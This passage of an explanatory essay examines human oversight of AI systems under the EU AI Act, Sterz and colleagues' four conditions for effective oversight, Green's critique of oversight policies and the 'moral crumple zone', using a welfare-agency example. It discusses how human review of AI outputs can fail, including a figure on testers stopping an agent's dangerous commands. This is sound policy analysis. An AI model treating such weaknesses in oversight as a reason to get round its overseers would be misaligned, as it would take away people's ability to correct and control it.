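| Systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Systems already on the market or in use and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

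The welfare agency would therefore have until August 2030 to comply if it started using its software in 2026 and left the design unchanged. The same regulation weakened a broader duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that employees who work with AI knew enough about it, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. The separate requirement for trained overseers of high-risk systems remains.

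Many AI agents may fall outside Article 14, which covers only high-risk systems. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. For instance, a coding agent that tidies up a company's old branches probably isn't high-risk. They also think the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

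### Four conditions for effective oversight

A person can have every power listed in Article 14 and still fail to prevent harm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the purpose of oversight. It defines a person as effective if and only if she has enough power to change the outcome (causal power), knows enough about the situation (epistemic access), can decide on an action and carry it out (self-control), and wants to do the job properly (fitting intentions). How much of each she needs depends on the system and the risk.

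In an eight-hour day, an official at the welfare agency might review 60 recommendations to stop a benefit, or one every eight minutes. She can press a button to overrule the software. But if her manager routinely restored the software's recommendations, the button would be what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", which only seems to make a difference. They would not count it as causal power. Timing also matters, because if payments stop as soon as the software makes its recommendation, a family may miss the rent before she restores them.

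The official also has to be able to recognise a wrong recommendation. Suppose the software has credited a claimant with the wages of someone else who has the same name. She can discover this if she sees where the figure came from and can compare it with the claimant's documents, but not if she sees only a risk score of 87 out of 100. She needs to know the benefit rules too, since an unusual household may be entitled to a payment that looks like an error.

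Eight minutes may be enough for a simple case, but not for one with 30 pages of documents. By the fiftieth case she may be too tired to concentrate. Sterz and colleagues treat this lapse as a failure of self-control even if she is conscientious, because a job can be so dull that a normal person can't help losing attention.

Finally, she may have reasons to accept recommendations that she doubts. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must both prevent unfair hiring and invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict when the only way to remedy unfairness is to invite people who appear less suitable. The official has a similar conflict if her office must meet a savings target. Holding her accountable could make this worse, because if she has to write a report only when she overrules the software, agreeing with it becomes the safer choice.

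The AI Act covers these conditions unevenly:

| Condition | What Articles 14 and 26 require | What could still go wrong at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to override and stop the system, and the necessary authority | The manager reverses her decisions |
| Epistemic access | The ability to understand the system and interpret its output, and the necessary training | She sees a score but not the evidence behind it |
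| Self-control | Awareness of automation bias, and the necessary support | She has 60 cases a day |
| Fitting intentions | Nothing explicit | Her office has a savings target |

Awareness of automation bias is a weak protection, judging by the pilots who shut down an engine after a false alert although they had insisted they would not. "Necessary support" could be read generously to include a manageable number of cases, but this is not explicit in the article. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) relates the same four conditions to research on job design. It accepts that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing a system badly, but suggests that more satisfying work could encourage better intentions. The agency could also remove one bad incentive directly by asking the official for a short written reason for either agreeing or disagreeing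 with the software.

### What policies assume people can do

Doubts about these laws predate the AI Act. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty-three were proposed or enacted laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned two controversial US risk assessment tools, one used in criminal justice and the other to screen families.

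The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Canada requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems. Washington State lets agencies use facial recognition in some cases, but requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions. An official who approves everything the system recommends might satisfy a rule against fully automated decisions, unless the rule also defines what the review must involve.

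Governments that require human oversight hope to combine the consistency of an algorithm with a person's ability to consider individual circumstances. Green found that these policies assume people can catch mistaken or biased predictions and depart from the algorithm when a case calls for it. He concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably perform any of the functions the policies give them. As a result, he argues, the policies create a false sense of security, because a government can justify adopting a flawed algorithm by saying that somebody will check it.

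Green's verdict on people's abilities is somewhat too sweeping. Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed and cite cases in which operators did catch a system's errors. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people working with AI did better on average than either did alone when people alone outperformed the AI alone. But Green's criticism of the policies needs only the weaker claim that nobody can assume in advance that a particular official will improve on a particular algorithm, and the evidence supports that claim.

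### The moral crumple zone

Green also warns that oversight policies let agencies and software companies shift the blame for an algorithm's harms to the lower-level staff who operate it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which is built to crumple and absorb the force of a crash. In a 2019 paper quoted by The Straits Times, she wrote that the human in a complex automated system may become, by accident or by design, a component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the whole system fails.

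The Uber crash in Tempe fits this description only in part. The alarm came too late to help the operator, but she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe if she had not been looking at her phone, so she had some control that she failed to use. If an operator had been watching the road and the alarm was still his first sign of danger, he would have had no control, and blaming him because he was in the driver's seat would make him a crumple zone.

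Sterz and colleagues' conditions help distinguish the two operators. They hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. If she also has fitting intentions, she is effective. An official whose agency denies her the evidence or time to judge a case is therefore not morally responsible for the result, even if her name is on the decision. Several people can also be responsible for the same harm, so an official's carelessness does not excuse the managers who gave her 60 cases a day.

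People seem to feel less responsible for an outcome when they had no meaningful choice. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a system in a scenario that involved a drone crash. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those with one. The result does not establish whether a meaningful choice made people better at preventing errors, but it suggests that officials could be blamed for decisions they never felt were their own.

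### The case for requiring a person

Catching errors is only one reason to require human oversight. Green, despite his criticism, gives several others. Fixed rules can't adapt to cases their designers did not foresee, and some decisions call for ethical judgement about one person's circumstances. People tend to find decisions by algorithms less fair and less trustworthy, and being evaluated by an algorithm can feel dehumanising. People affected by an automated decision also often get no notice of it and no real opportunity to inspect or challenge it.

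An official therefore needs different things depending on why the law puts her there:

| Purpose | What the official needs | A sign that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Evidence or judgement that the software lacks | She overrules wrong recommendations much more often than right ones |
| Letting people contest decisions | The claimant's side of the story, and authority to change the result | Claimants with good objections win |
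| Respecting people's dignity | Time to listen, and freedom to consider unusual circumstances | Claimants feel that someone considered their case |
| Having someone answerable | Real control over the decision, and an understanding of the reasons for it | She can explain the decision and could have decided otherwise |

Despite evidence that people are poor at catching errors, human oversight can still serve its other three purposes. A claimant may reasonably want a hearing even if the official is no more accurate than the software. But an official who approves everything in a few seconds serves none of the four purposes.

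The right to contest a decision can also reduce errors, because the claimant usually knows things that the official does not. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations to stop a benefit, of which 100 are wrong. If the official catches 13.6 per cent of the wrong ones, the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands, 86 families wrongly lose their benefit. If half of these families appeal, and the appeals office corrects 80 per cent of those mistakes, 34 families get their benefit back. Appeals then correct more than twice as many errors as the first review. But 43 families never appeal, perhaps because they don't understand the decision letter or can't wait for an answer, so appeals can't replace a careful first decision.

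### Showing that oversight works before relying on it

Green proposes that a government agency should have to complete two stages before it can use an algorithm. It would first explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, suits the decision badly or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, whoever oversees it. The agency would then publish this justification, which would have to pass a public, democratic review. Green doesn't want governments to ban algorithms altogether, or to abandon human oversight and let algorithms decide alone.

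The welfare agency could produce such evidence by testing officials on old cases whose correct outcome it has since established. Some officials would see the software's recommendations and others only the case files, all at the normal pace of 60 cases a day. The agency could then measure how often officials overrule right and wrong recommendations, and whether they correct errors less often for some groups of claimants, a bias that an overall average would not show. It could also run the software alone on the same cases to see whether the officials improve on it.

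The agency would still have to decide how bad each kind of error is. Suppose that of 1,000 recommendations to stop a benefit, 900 are right and 100 are wrong, and that officials overrule 13.6 per cent of the wrong ones and 3 per cent of the right ones. They correct about 14 errors and introduce 27 new ones, so the software alone would be more accurate. But the new errors let ineligible families keep a benefit, while the corrected errors would have taken one from eligible families. If the agency considers wrongly stopping a benefit three times as bad as wrongly paying one, the corrections make up for about 41 new errors, more than the 27 that officials introduce. Green's second stage would have the agency make this choice in public, which is a good reason to include it.

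Green's proposal has drawbacks. Officials may check more carefully in a trial than in ordinary work, and the result may no longer hold after a software update or a change in the caseload. A small agency may not have enough suitable old cases. Delay can also do harm if the present system is worse, and Green cites evidence that algorithms make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants do. A limited trial with repeated measurements would reduce these problems, although it would expose some claimants to an unproven system. If the software is already in use, the agency would not have to delay its introduction and could run the first tests well before the 2030 deadline.
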